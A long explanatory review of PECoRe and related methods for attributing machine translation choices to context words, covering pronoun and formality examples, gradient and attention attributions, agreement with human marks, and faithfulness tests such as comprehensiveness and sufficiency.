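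The labels don't explain the poor result for relative context saliency, since the other metrics were tested against the same labels. Sarti and colleagues conclude that a model's total reliance on context doesn't reliably predict whether a particular token is context-sensitive. This fits Tiedemann and Scherrer's finding that "yes" and "yeah" were among the words for which the model attended most to the previous subtitle.

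Because the selector compares each token only with others in the same sentence, it will usually flag something even when the context hardly matters. If nine tokens have a KL divergence of 0.001 and a tenth has 0.01, the threshold is about 0.005 and the selector flags the tenth, although the context barely changed its prediction. A fixed minimum score for all sentences would prevent this. Without one, PECoRe is better at showing which word in a sentence was most sensitive to context than at showing whether any word was sensitive to it at all.

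### Real dependence that counts as an error

Sarti and colleagues inspected the flagged words that didn't match the SCAT+ labels and found that several did depend on context, in a way the dataset doesn't cover. SCAT+ labels only pronouns whose gender is in question. The French word for "you" can also depend on context, because a translator choosing between the formal or plural "vous" and the informal "tu" or "toi" should usually keep to the form already used between two speakers.

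In one SCAT+ example about a demon, the earlier French addresses the listener as "vous". The model translates "And it's powerless without you" as "Et il est impuissant sans vous". The dataset labels "il", which agrees with the masculine "démon", but the metrics also flagged "vous". In another example, a speaker has already used "tu" to threaten someone. The model translates "Now it is with you as well" as "Maintenant elle est aussi avec toi", and the metrics flagged "toi". English uses "you" for both "vous" and "toi", so the model had good reason to use the earlier French to choose between them.

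Flagging a word that has no label lowers the score. If the selector flags "il" and "vous" but only "il" has a label, the F1 for labelled words is 0.67. If it flags only "vous", the F1 is zero.

There is independent evidence that formality depends on context. *When Does Translation Require Context?* trained models on transcripts of TED talks to translate from English into 14 languages, then looked for patterns among the words with the highest P-CXMI. One pattern was formality. For example, the French translation of "Your daughter? Your niece?" begins both questions with the formal "Votre". Other patterns included pronoun choice, consistent word choice, verb forms, and words that English omits but the other language needs.

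Context can also affect details that no translator would think to mark. In another demonstration by Sarti and colleagues, an ordinary mBART-50 model translated the story of the stolen cow, and the only token flagged in the final sentence was the one containing the apostrophe in "n'avons". The model used a curved apostrophe, as it had in the earlier French, but used a straight one without context. The token's KL divergence was 3.505, and the threshold for the sentence was 1.08. The pronoun "elle", which agrees with the French for "cow", fell below the threshold. The apostrophe's score had raised that threshold, which may have kept the more interesting effect of context on "elle" from being flagged.

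Sarti and colleagues argue that their scores are a lower bound on how well the metrics work, because the labels cover only two kinds of context dependence. The formality examples partly support this. But the paper shows only four and doesn't report what share of the unmatched detections were real. A selector that nearly always flags something will also produce false alarms.

Broader labels would help to separate the two. *When Does Translation Require Context?* also provides automatic taggers for the five patterns it identifies. The formality tagger marks a pronoun when a word with the same level of formality has already appeared in the document, which should catch the "vous" in the demon example. When native speakers checked the French tags on a sample of 50 utterances, they found no errors for formality or pronouns, but fewer than half of the tags for omitted words were right. P-CXMI was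 higher overall on tagged words than on untagged ones. The taggers could be used to test PECoRe's first step more widely, though they don't mark the cues a translator would use.

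## Linking those words to cues and scoring the whole pipeline

PECoRe's second step searches the context for words that influenced each word flagged in the first step. Sarti and colleagues call this contextual cues imputation. In one of their examples, about a cave north of Mecca, their version of mBART-50 translates "cave" as "grotte", a feminine noun. The next English sentence begins "In fact, it is not easy to find". With the context, the model translates this as "En fait, elle n'est pas facile à trouver". Without the context, it produces "En fait, ce n'est pas simple à trouver", where "ce" doesn't have to agree with any noun.

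### From a flagged word to its cue

For the cave sentence, the procedure works as follows.

1. The first step flags "elle" as context-sensitive.
2. PECoRe removes the context, gives the model the translation up to the flagged word ("En fait,") and lets it continue. The model continues with "ce".
3. PECoRe turns the two predictions, with and without context, into a single number called the attribution target.
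4. An attribution method scores every input token for its contribution to that number. PECoRe then discards the scores for the current sentence and keeps those for the earlier ones.
5. A selector picks the context tokens with high enough scores. Here it picks "grotte", and PECoRe outputs the pair "grotte" and "elle".

PECoRe outputs several pairs when a flagged word has several cues. It can't output a cue from the sentence it is translating, because step 4 discards those scores. This works for SCAT+, where every example has its cue in an earlier sentence, but PECoRe would fail on SCAT examples where the translator marked only a word near the pronoun.

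The procedure also works when the model would have written the same word without the context, because the word's probability usually still changes. In the demonstration with the stolen cow, the model wrote "il" with and without the context. PECoRe still traced "il" to two English words, "cow" with a score of 1.524 and "animal" with 1.472, both above the selector's threshold of 0.71.

### Gradients and the choice of target

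The attribution method that Sarti and colleagues mainly use comes from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) by Kayo Yin, who also led the SCAT study, and Graham Neubig. A contrastive attribution explains why a model predicted a word instead of a particular alternative, while an ordinary one explains only why it predicted the word. For example, "meowing" and "screaming" are both grammatical after "The cat is", so if a model predicts "meowing" and not "screaming", the reason must be the meaning of "cat". An explanation of "meowing" alone would mix grammatical reasons with those based on meaning.

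The score for a context token $c$ is the contrastive gradient norm

$$a_c = \lVert \nabla_c f \rVert$$

where $f$ is the attribution target. It measures how strongly $f$ responds to a tiny change in the token's vector. Sarti and colleagues tried two targets, both familiar from the first step: the probability difference for the flagged word $\hat y_t$, and KL divergence.

The probability difference is less contrastive than it looks. The probability that it subtracts comes from a run without the context, so changing a context token can't affect it, and its gradient is zero:

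$$\nabla_c P_{\text{diff}} = \nabla_c P_{\text{ctx}}(\hat y_t)$$

With this target as printed, the score for "grotte" depends only on how strongly the probability of "elle" responds to it, and the alternative "ce" has no effect. In Yin and Neubig's original method, the model predicts both words from the same input, so "ce" also affects the score.

KL divergence keeps the contrast. Its gradient is

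$$\nabla_c D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v \log\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}\, \nabla_c P_{\text{ctx}}(v)$$

so the context affects each word's probability, and the formula weights that effect by how much more likely the word is with the context than without it. (The derivative has another term, which vanishes because the probabilities always sum to one.)

Take the earlier example where the context raises "elle" from 0.20 to 0.70 and lowers "il" from 0.70 to 0.20, while a third word stays at 0.10. The weights are 1.25 for "elle", −1.25 for "il" and 0 for the third word, so the gradient is

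$$1.25\,\big(\nabla_c P_{\text{ctx}}(\text{elle}) - \nabla_c P_{\text{ctx}}(\text{il})\big)$$

Apart from the constant, this is Yin and Neubig's contrast between "elle" and "il". Suppose that a small change to one context token moves 0.01 of probability from "il" to "elle", and the same change to another token moves 0.01 from the third word to "elle". The probability difference changes by 0.01 in both cases. KL divergence changes by about 0.025 in the first case and 0.0125 in the second, so it gives a higher score to the token that affects the choice between the two pronouns.

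With either target, the score is the length of a vector, so it has no sign and doesn't show whether a context word made the flagged word more or less likely. In the stolen-cow example, "animal" supports "il" and "cow" should favour "elle", but their scores are nearly equal. Human marks do have a direction, since translators highlighted words that helped them choose the right translation. A context word that made the model's choice less likely could therefore count as matching a marked cue.

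### Which methods depend on the word being explained

For comparison, Sarti and colleagues also scored the context tokens with attention weights, using either the average over all heads and layers or the best head for each dataset. Both versions use only the run with context.

Gradient scores depend on which word one wants to explain, but attention weights don't. When the model predicts the pronoun, it computes its attention weights and combines information from the earlier tokens before it calculates the probabilities of "elle", "ce" and every other word. The weights are therefore the same whether one wants to explain why the model ranked "elle" above "ce" or above "la". A gradient calculation starts from a number computed from the output probabilities and works backwards, so a different number produces different scores.

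Sarti and colleagues call methods of the second kind target-dependent. Methods that add noise to an input token and measure how much the predicted word's probability changes are also target-dependent, but attention rollout is not.

Value zeroing doesn't measure a token's effect on the output probabilities either. In attention, each token has a value vector, which contains the information that other tokens receive from it. Value zeroing sets this vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' representations change. If zeroing "grotte" greatly changes the representation at the pronoun's position, then "grotte" contributed a lot to that representation. But this doesn't show whether the change affected the probability of "elle", "ce" or neither.

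A method that ignores the explained word can still agree well with human marks. When the next word is a pronoun, much of the useful context may well be about gender, and an attention head could reliably attend to it. The method is more likely to fail when several properties of the next word depend on different parts of the context, such as when an earlier noun determines a pronoun's gender and an earlier greeting determines its formality.

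### Starting from given words or detected words

Sarti and colleagues scored the second step in two settings, using macro F1 to compare the selected cues with the human marks. In the gold setting, they gave PECoRe the word that the dataset labels as context-sensitive, such as the ambiguous pronoun, and it selected only the cues for that word. This is the usual kind of plausibility test, and it assumes perfect detection. In the end-to-end setting, PECoRe first detected context-sensitive words using KL divergence, then selected cues for the words it had detected.

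A mistake in the first step carries over to the second. Suppose a translator marked only "grotte" in the cave example, and the selector picks "grotte" and one unmarked word for "elle". Half of the selected words are right and no marked word is missing, so F1 for marked words is 0.67. If the first step also flags "facile", and the second step picks two more unmarked words for it, pooling the cues leaves only one correct word in four, and F1 falls to 0.4. If the first step flags "facile" but misses "elle", PECoRe never looks for the pronoun's cue, and F1 is probably zero even though the second step would have found "grotte".

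The second step can't correct a false alarm either, because its selector, like the one in the first step, will nearly always pick something. In the demonstration by Sarti and colleagues where the first step flagged a curved apostrophe instead of "elle", the second step selected four earlier French tokens with curved apostrophes (scores between 0.002 and 0.007) and the English word "stable" (0.002). The threshold was so low that the output shows it as 0.00. The earlier apostrophes are a sensible explanation for an apostrophe, but "stable" is not, and none of the five tokens would match a translator's mark for the pronoun.

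PECoRe loses some points for finding real dependencies that the annotators didn't mark. In the demon example, the first step correctly flagged "vous", but the score falls if the second step then selects an earlier "vous", because the SCAT+ marks don't cover formality. The gap between the gold and end-to-end scores therefore includes these unmarked dependencies as well as missed words and false alarms.

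### Results of the two settings

Sarti and colleagues published the scores as plots without a table of values, so it is easier to see which scores are higher than by how much. The Hugging Face collection *PECoRe @ ICLR 2024* contains the released models and datasets, which are most of what someone would need to recompute the scores.

The gradient methods were the most robust across the datasets with either target. Although the KL target has better contrast, the authors report no clear advantage for it in their summary. One reason may be that both targets respond to the probability of the word the model wrote, and in most sentences the same few context words may affect both that probability and those of the alternatives.

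#### Models with only source context

With every method, the cues were easier to find for the model that received only English context than for the one that received both languages. Sarti and colleagues relate this to earlier evidence that models have trouble using long contexts. But the source-only models' translations of SCAT+ depended on the context less often. The last two columns are percentages of examples.

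| Model | Context | BLEU | Correct pronoun | Correct only with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpusMT small | source | 36.1 | 84 | 42 |
| OpusMT small | source and target | 39.1 | 81 | 59 |
| OpusMT large | source | 38.4 | 83 | 41 |
| OpusMT large | source and target | 40.3 | 83 | 58 |
| mBART-50 | source | 33.5 | 87 | 42 |
| mBART-50 | source and target | 37.6 | 82 | 55 |

For all three models, adding the target context raised the share of pronouns that were translated correctly only because of the context by 13 to 17 points, and it also improved BLEU. The version that used context better therefore had less plausible rationales, so a higher cue score doesn't necessarily mean better use of context.

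The two versions also had different marks to match. A source-only model doesn't see the earlier French, so only marks on English words count for it. In the example of the two plants, the translator marked "plantes" but not "plants", so a source-only model that relied on "plants" would get no credit. A model with both contexts can get the same information from either word, and it may rely on one when the translator happened to mark the other. Having both contexts to draw on probably makes the marks harder to match, even for a model that uses its context well.

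The comparison also doesn't control for a difference in training. The names of the released models and the training commands of Sarti and colleagues indicate that the source-only models were trained with a tenth of their context words randomly dropped, while the models with target context were trained with none dropped. A model trained with missing context words may learn to spread its reliance over several words, or to use the remaining ones differently. We can't tell how much this affected the cue scores without training both kinds of model the same way.

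#### The end-to-end drop

Scores fell when PECoRe had to detect the context-sensitive words itself. They fell more on SCAT+ and the pronoun half of DiscEval-MT than on the word-choice half. Sarti and colleagues note that the two pronoun sets are closest to the models' fine-tuning data, and conclude that the standard test may overestimate plausibility on familiar kinds of text.

The warning is reasonable because the gold setting gives the method the word to explain, which nobody provides in practice. But the pattern could also have a cause other than familiarity. The large OpusMT model needed the context for only 10 percent of the word-choice examples, compared with 58 percent on SCAT+. If the model didn't use the context to choose a word, the second step had no real cue to find, even when it started from the right word. A score already poor in the gold setting would then have less room to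 fall. Testing pronouns from a source other than film subtitles, at the same level of context dependence, would separate the two explanations.

The best attention head's score fell the most in the end-to-end setting. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a head which suits one phenomenon may not suit the others that the first step finds. For instance, a head that links pronouns to nouns need not link one apostrophe to another. Choosing the head using the same human marks probably also inflated its gold score, and changing the starting words would remove some of that advantage. The gradient methods involved no such choice, and their scores fell less.

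Every method's scores also varied a lot from one example to the next, partly because of how F1 is calculated. When a translator marked a single word, a selector that picks only that word gets an F1 of 1 for marked words. The score falls to 0.67 if the selector also picks one other word, to 0.5 if it picks two others, and to 0 if it misses the marked word. Macro F1 includes the unmarked words, which reduces these jumps but doesn't remove them. With this much variation, a good median score is a poor guide to whether the cues for a particular sentence are right.

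### Running the pipeline on text without marks

Since PECoRe can find both the words and their cues, it can also process unannotated translations. Sarti and colleagues ran it on Flores-101, a test set of groups of three to five consecutive sentences from English Wikipedia, and inspected the word-cue pairs it found. They used KL divergence for both steps.

In one passage, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The next sentence begins "In a carriage, they traveled back to Paris". Without context, the large OpusMT model correctly used the masculine "ils", the French default for a mixed group. With context, it wrote the feminine "elles", and PECoRe traced the pronoun to the phrase about the market women, so the model seems to have linked "they" to the women. As with the parasite and the drug, a rationale that a translator would never give may explain a model's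 mistake well.

Another passage describes South Africa's "26-00 win against Zambia" in rugby, and mBART-50 translated the score as "26:00". The previous sentence gives the games' start time as "10:00", which PECoRe selected as the cue. Without context, the model translated the score as just "26", which is also wrong. No existing test set would have caught this error, because its creators would have had to anticipate it.

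The third case starts with a mistranslation in the context. A text about the Sámi people says that reindeer husbandry is an important livelihood, and mBART-50 translated "reindeer" as "renards", which means foxes. The model repeated "renards" when the word came up again in the next sentence, but correctly wrote "rennes" when it translated that sentence without the context. PECoRe linked the second mistake to the first. Repeating an earlier translation is normally good practice, and a translator would look for it in the word-choice tests. Contrastive tests would miss this failure because they supply a correct reference translation as target context.

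Context also helped in many cases. Given a text about a man whose doorbell was too quiet, the OpusMT model translated "door bell" as "sonnette" (doorbell) instead of "porte" (door). In a text about an electoral council, it expanded the acronym CEP correctly, whereas without the context it had turned the council into a European one.

A missing cue can also be informative. In a medical text, the model translated "MS" as "la maladie" (the illness), although it used the correct French acronym, "SEP", without context. PECoRe selected the English "MS" in the previous sentence but not "sclérose en plaques", the French term for the disease, which was also there. Sarti and colleagues suggest this may be why the model used a more general word.

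Without human marks, PECoRe can list places where the context changed the translation, with candidate cues for each. Comparing the two translations already shows that the context introduced "elles", "26:00" and "renards". The cues help someone guess which part of the context was responsible, and they can suggest kinds of dependence that nobody has annotated yet.

A person still has to decide whether each pair makes sense, however, so the output is not a plausibility score. That person sees the cue and the word together, which makes it easy to think of an explanation that connects them. The link between "10:00" and "26:00" is convincing because they look alike, but checking it would require changing the time in the context and seeing whether the score changes. Sarti and colleagues also chose which examples to publish, so the 6 of 18 they label as incorrect don't show how often context causes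 errors. They don't report what share of all the pairs they found reasonable.

### Later uses

The `attribute-context` command in the Inseq library has largely replaced the original code. Sarti and colleagues recommend it because it is more robust and supports both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. For a decoder-only model, the context can be any text before the request. In one demonstration, they asked Zephyr, a conversational model with 7 billion parameters, for a short story about "Florbz". Without context, the model invented a creature that was half flower and half bee. With a system instruction that described Florbz as a planet, it wrote about an alien living there, and PECoRe linked words in the story to the matching parts of the instruction.

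Most later applications concern question answering, where the context consists of retrieved documents and the cues can serve as citations. *ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, calls this task context attribution and offers another method for it. *From Insights to Impact* (Sarti, 2026) describes MIRAGE, an adaptation of PECoRe that adds source citations to a model's answers, and reports that these citations are as good as or better than those models write themselves. Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, used the attributions to filter documents, keeping only the sentences that influenced the output. An answer can still be wrong when its citation is correct. When asked the age of a fictional church, Zephyr wrongly answered 143 years, although PECoRe correctly traced the answer to the construction date in the text.

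None of these applications repeats the end-to-end comparison with translators' marks. In the closest recent translation study, Hackenbuchner and colleagues used Inseq on English–German translations to find which words affect the gender a model gives to a person. They name PECoRe as a possible next step, but they wrote their contrasting translations by hand. For each of the 60 sentences, they switched the gender in OPUS-MT's translation, for example from "Berater" (male counselor) to "Beraterin" (female counselor). OPUS-MT had chosen the masculine in 88.3 percent of cases. They then scored how much each English word contributed to the first token that differed between the two versions.

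Unlike PECoRe's contrast, this one explains why the model chose one gender over the other, whether or not the model would have chosen differently without some part of the text. Someone also has to write the alternative, while PECoRe gets one automatically by removing the context. Removing the context wouldn't work here because all the relevant words are in the same sentence as the word the model has to translate.

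In 81.67 percent of the sentences, at least one annotator had marked the word with the highest score. Hackenbuchner and colleagues also tried several selectors. The best one took the top words until they made up 20 percent of the total attribution, and reached an overlap of 83.33 percent. Raising the limit to 50 percent lowered the overlap to 75.33 percent.

These figures are high, but the test was generous. Sentences averaged about 20 words and had 20 annotators, so a large share of the words may have had at least one mark. Hackenbuchner and colleagues don't report how often a randomly chosen word would have matched. When they counted only words that at least two people had marked, the best overlap fell to 68.33 percent. Before scoring, they also removed articles, punctuation, the word for the person and the end-of-sentence token, although the end-of-sentence token was among those with the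 highest attribution. Their measure counts how many words in the model's rationale people had marked, but not how many marked words the rationale left out.

Nouns and verbs made up about 60 percent of the words with high attribution, whereas people were most affected by proper nouns and adjectives. The high-attribution words were also mostly next to the person in the sentence's grammatical structure, while people often marked words further away. The two sets of words can therefore overlap heavily despite differing in part of speech and grammatical distance, particularly when the annotators mark much of the sentence.

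## Why agreement with human marks does not establish what caused the choice

Suppose that a model translates the infirmary line correctly, with "il", and an attribution method highlights "rapport", the word a translator would mark. It is tempting to conclude that the model chose the pronoun because of the noun. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. A translator marked "rapport" as the word that justifies "il".
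2. The model wrote "il".
3. The attribution method gave "rapport" a high score.
4. Therefore, the model wrote "il" because of "rapport".

### Checking the premises

The first premise holds because "rapport" is masculine and masculine nouns take the pronoun "il". But this is a fact about French, and it would be true even if the model had never received the context.

The second premise could be true for several reasons, including that the model always writes the masculine pronoun. On SCAT+, about three in ten of the large OpusMT model's correct pronouns didn't need any word from the earlier sentences.

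The second premise can also be false without lowering the agreement score. Sarti and colleagues scored the cues on their full test sets, including the 17 percent of SCAT+ examples where this model didn't write the expected pronoun. In those examples, the marks justify the expected pronoun rather than what the model wrote. If the model wrote "elle" for the report, an attribution that pointed to "rapport" would get full credit, although a masculine noun is an unlikely reason for a feminine pronoun. Sarti and colleagues saw similar trends in the examples that were correct only with context, so the wrong translations probably didn't change which methods did best.

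The third premise is only about a method's output. Another method might have highlighted "her", and the first method would then get the higher agreement score even though no one had tested what caused the model's choice.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the attribution is also faithful. The first premise is then unnecessary, because if a faithful method gives "rapport" a high score, the noun influenced the choice whether or not a translator marked it. The marks instead help show whether the model's choice had a good basis.

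One could retreat to a weaker claim, that agreement at least makes it more likely that the model relied on the marked word. This depends on how often the method would agree with the marks anyway. Suppose a model relies on the marked noun in half of the examples. Method A agrees with the marks in 80 percent of those examples and in 10 percent of the others. When it agrees, the probability that the model relied on the noun is

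$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

Method B usually highlights the nearest noun, whatever the model does, and agrees with the human marks in 70 percent of examples of both kinds. Its agreement therefore leaves the probability at 0.5 and provides no evidence about the model. An agreement score would still rank method B above method A, which agrees with the marks in only 45 percent of examples overall.

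### Four cases

Whether the model relies on the marked cue and whether the attribution is faithful are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | Faithful attribution | Unfaithful attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on "rapport" | Highlights "rapport": high agreement | Could highlight a comma: low agreement, unless it hits "rapport" by luck |
| Model relies on something else | Highlights the other word: low agreement | Could highlight "rapport": high agreement |

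A low score may mean that the model used the wrong word and the attribution showed this accurately. This probably happened when the model of Dinarelli and colleagues attended to "drug" instead of "parasite". A low score may also mean that the attribution missed what the model used. This could explain the low scores on the pronouns for "homosexuality", which the same model got right.

High agreement is just as ambiguous. Ferreira and colleagues' sentiment classifiers learned to put top-layer attention on the words that people had marked, but they did not come to rely much more on those words. Someone who saw only the attention would have placed the classifiers in the top left of the table, when they belonged nearer the bottom right.

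### An explainer that never consults the model

An "explainer" could consist of only a coreference tool that reads the English text and the reference French, finds the noun that the pronoun refers to, and scores that noun 1 and every other word 0. It would have no access to the translation model.

This explainer would probably agree well with SCAT, because the antecedent was the word translators marked most often. Voita and colleagues came close to running this experiment in their Russian study. Their coreference tool matched the human assessors slightly more often than the model's attention did. If agreement were the only criterion, the tool would count as a better explanation of the translation model than the model's attention.

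Its score would also be the same for a well-trained model, a model that always writes "il" and a model with random weights. Without further evidence, we can't learn anything about a particular model from such a measure.

The coreference tool would also pass some tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe tests that reject a method if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions, or for similar inputs with similar outputs. The tool passes the first test automatically because it gives every model the same explanation, and it should do well on the second. It would fail if different decisions also had to have different explanations, because it highlights "rapport" whether the model wrote "il" or "elle". It would also fail a test that removes "rapport" and checks whether the model's choice changes.

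The same problem arises with language models that explain why people make decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a result supports an explanation only if weaker rivals would fail to produce it. One such rival is a system that predicts the choice and then adds a convincing story. If this rival would pass the same evaluation as the model, the model's passing shows only that it can predict and narrate. For context attributions, the corresponding rival is the coreference tool, which studies of agreement could include as a baseline.

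Real attribution methods do use the model. A gradient for "il" comes from the same calculation that produced the probability of "il". But a method can use the model's numbers and still mostly reflect properties of the text. For example, an attention head that always attends to the nearest noun would do so even in sentences where the noun's gender doesn't matter. To show that agreement reflects what caused the model's decision, one would have to show that agreement falls when the decision has a different cause.

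### What the marks leave out

Even a perfectly faithful attribution could disagree with the marks for reasons that have nothing to do with a fault in the model.

One reason is that a text can contain several cues for the same choice, and the human marks may cover only some of them. In a DiscEval-MT example, a speaker asks how someone knows that "the woman" won't turn out like all the others, in French "la femme ne finira pas comme toutes les autres". The next sentence, "This one's different", becomes "Celle-ci est différente", with a feminine pronoun. Sarti and colleagues mark "woman" and "femme" as the cues, but "la" and "toutes" are also feminine, and either is good evidence for "Celle-ci". A model that relied on "toutes" would get no credit for using that evidence, while an attribution method that wrongly showed the model relying on "femme" would get full credit.

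The marks also cover only one property of the word. In SCAT, that property is gender, but to write "il" the model must also rank it above "ce", a plural pronoun and a repetition of the noun. Sarti and colleagues point out that a language model's output has to satisfy several independent requirements, such as grammar and topical coherence, which a single attribution score can hardly capture. If a word in the context raised the probability of "il" by making "ce" less likely, a faithful method would highlight that word, but it would count as an error when compared with the human marks. The same happens with words that determine formality, which SCAT+ doesn't label.

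The reason a person gives for a choice may also differ from its cause. As Wang notes, research in psychology has found that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and can give convincing reasons even for choices that an experimenter has secretly altered. A translator might pick "il" out of habit, notice "rapport" afterwards and mark it in good faith. The mark would still be correct about French grammar, but it wouldn't be firm evidence of what caused the translator's choice, let alone the model's.

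### Why human rationales are a poor test of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should keep human judgment out of faithfulness tests. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, they can't provide correct explanations to compare with. Human rationales reflect what people think the model should do, whereas a good method must explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

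The argument is a bit too strong as stated, because people can know what a model relies on if they built the dependence into it, as in tests with planted shortcuts. The argument does apply to SCAT, because when the translators made their marks, nobody knew which words a model used.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn about the consequences of explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. In their example, a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction. They consider this possibly the worst case. A wrong explanation of a French pronoun matters much less, but researchers often use the same methods and scores for both kinds of task.

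### The dispute over attention

Researchers have argued most about this in the case of attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models on eight classification tasks and two question-answering tasks. Attention was often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance. They also looked for very different attention weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged, first by shuffling the weights and then by searching for the most different ones possible. They found such weights easily and concluded that attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations.

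Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients convincing but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand in each example, bypassing the part of the network that normally computes them, so the search doesn't show that any real model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can be *an* explanation even if others exist. A binary classifier combines the 179 weights of an average film review into a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same answer.

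They then trained complete "adversarial" models to match the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They measured the difference in attention with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. They also gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, to test whether the weights carried useful information. The table shows F1 scores for the prediction tasks, with all adversarial models trained at the same setting.

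| Measure | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Same model with uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial model | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Divergence from original attention | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Simple network, original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
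| Simple network, adversarial attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

These results give both sides some support. On the film reviews, the adversarial models classified about as well as the originals, though their attention was almost as different from the originals' as it could be. Two models can therefore reach the same decisions with attention that would get opposite scores for agreement with human marks. But in three of the four tasks, the original attention helped the simple network much more than the adversarial attention did, so it did contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two further datasets of news articles, on which uniform attention did almost as well as learned attention, because attention can't explain much if a model doesn't need it.

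These results fit what we know about attention and SCAT. A head that agrees with translators may well have learned something real about antecedents, as Voita and colleagues argued, but the model may still choose the pronoun in another way. The experiments used recurrent classifiers with one attention layer, though, and Wiegreffe and Pinter left translation-style models to later work. They note that predictions were hardest to change by shuffling in question answering, the most open-ended task, which suggests that choosing a word from a large vocabulary leaves less freedom than a yes-or-no decision. However, the 144 heads of a small translation model give information many more alternative paths.

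Later work has mostly combined attention with other evidence. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarizes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words and recorded how soon the decision changed. Attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention to explain a model's predictions of which laws are relevant to a case, citing the point about exclusivity. But it also removes the sentences with the highest attention to see whether the prediction changes.

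*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a case in which attention did not distinguish between two outcomes. The researchers told a language model not to use a particular word, then compared the times it avoided the word with the times it used it. On the prompts that most strongly favored the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.012 of the attention in successes and 0.011 in failures, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. An annotator might mark "Do not" as the cue, but its attention mass was the same whether or not the model followed the instruction. These figures are averages over heads, so a few important heads could still have differed.

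### Removing words to test an explanation

A more direct test is to remove the highlighted words and see what happens to the prediction. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), DeYoung and colleagues codified two such measures in 2020. They did so in ERASER, a benchmark for rationales. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its choice $j$ with the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the rationale is missing:

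$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency is the drop when *only* the rationale remains:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the model needed those words, and sufficiency near zero, because they were enough. For pronouns, $j$ would be the pronoun that the model wrote, and one would remove words only from the earlier sentences.

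Sarti and colleagues took both of their plausibility scores, macro F1 and the area measure, from ERASER, but did not report its comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores.

The masking experiment by Yin and colleagues resembles a comprehensiveness test, but it removed the words that translators had marked, so it tested whether the model relied on those words. Testing whether an attribution method is faithful requires removing the words that the method highlighted.

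An example from SCAT+ shows how the two measures can disagree. One character asks about a boat, and the French text is "Comment va le bateau ? Il craque de partout." The French translation of the next line, "Not as fast as it used to be", also begins with "Il". The earlier words "le", "bateau" and "Il" show that the boat is masculine. The next table uses invented probabilities, in which the second "Il" has a probability of 0.95 with the full context and 0.60 with no context.

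| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bateau" | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "le", "bateau", "Il" | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| a full stop | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

"Bateau" alone is nearly sufficient to produce the model's choice, but removing it has little effect because the other two words remain. A tester who measured only comprehensiveness, the effect of removing a word, would conclude that the model hardly uses "bateau".

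Sufficiency can mislead in the opposite way. If the model preferred the masculine so strongly that "Il" had a probability of 0.94 without any context, the full stop would have a sufficiency of 0.01 and look like an excellent explanation. Testers should therefore also report the score of an empty rationale.

Both measures judge a selected set of words. Faithfulness correlation, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper, attributes to Bhatt and colleagues, tests the scores themselves. The tester repeatedly replaces a random set $S$ of words, always the same number, with neutral values. If $\phi_j$ is the attribution of word $j$ and $s$ is the model's output score, the measure is the correlation over these sets between the observed drop and the total attribution of the replaced words:

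$$\text{Corr}_S\Big(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j\Big)$$

The coreference tool could do well on any of these tests only if the translation model really depended on the antecedent.

### Objections to removal tests

Removing words creates inputs that a model may never have seen in training. Kamp and colleagues note that the remaining text is often incomplete and ungrammatical, which can make a model behave erratically. The probability of "il" might fall because the context lost its masculine noun, or because "Comment va le ?" isn't a normal French sentence. But deleting words and masking them gave similar scores for the four classifiers they tested, so how words are removed may not matter much.

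*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Removing the entire context from the models of Sarti and colleagues meets the training requirement, because some of their training examples had no context. Removing single words meets it only for their source-only models, which seem to have been trained with a tenth of the context words dropped. For the models with both source and target context, the effect of removing a single cue would be harder to interpret.

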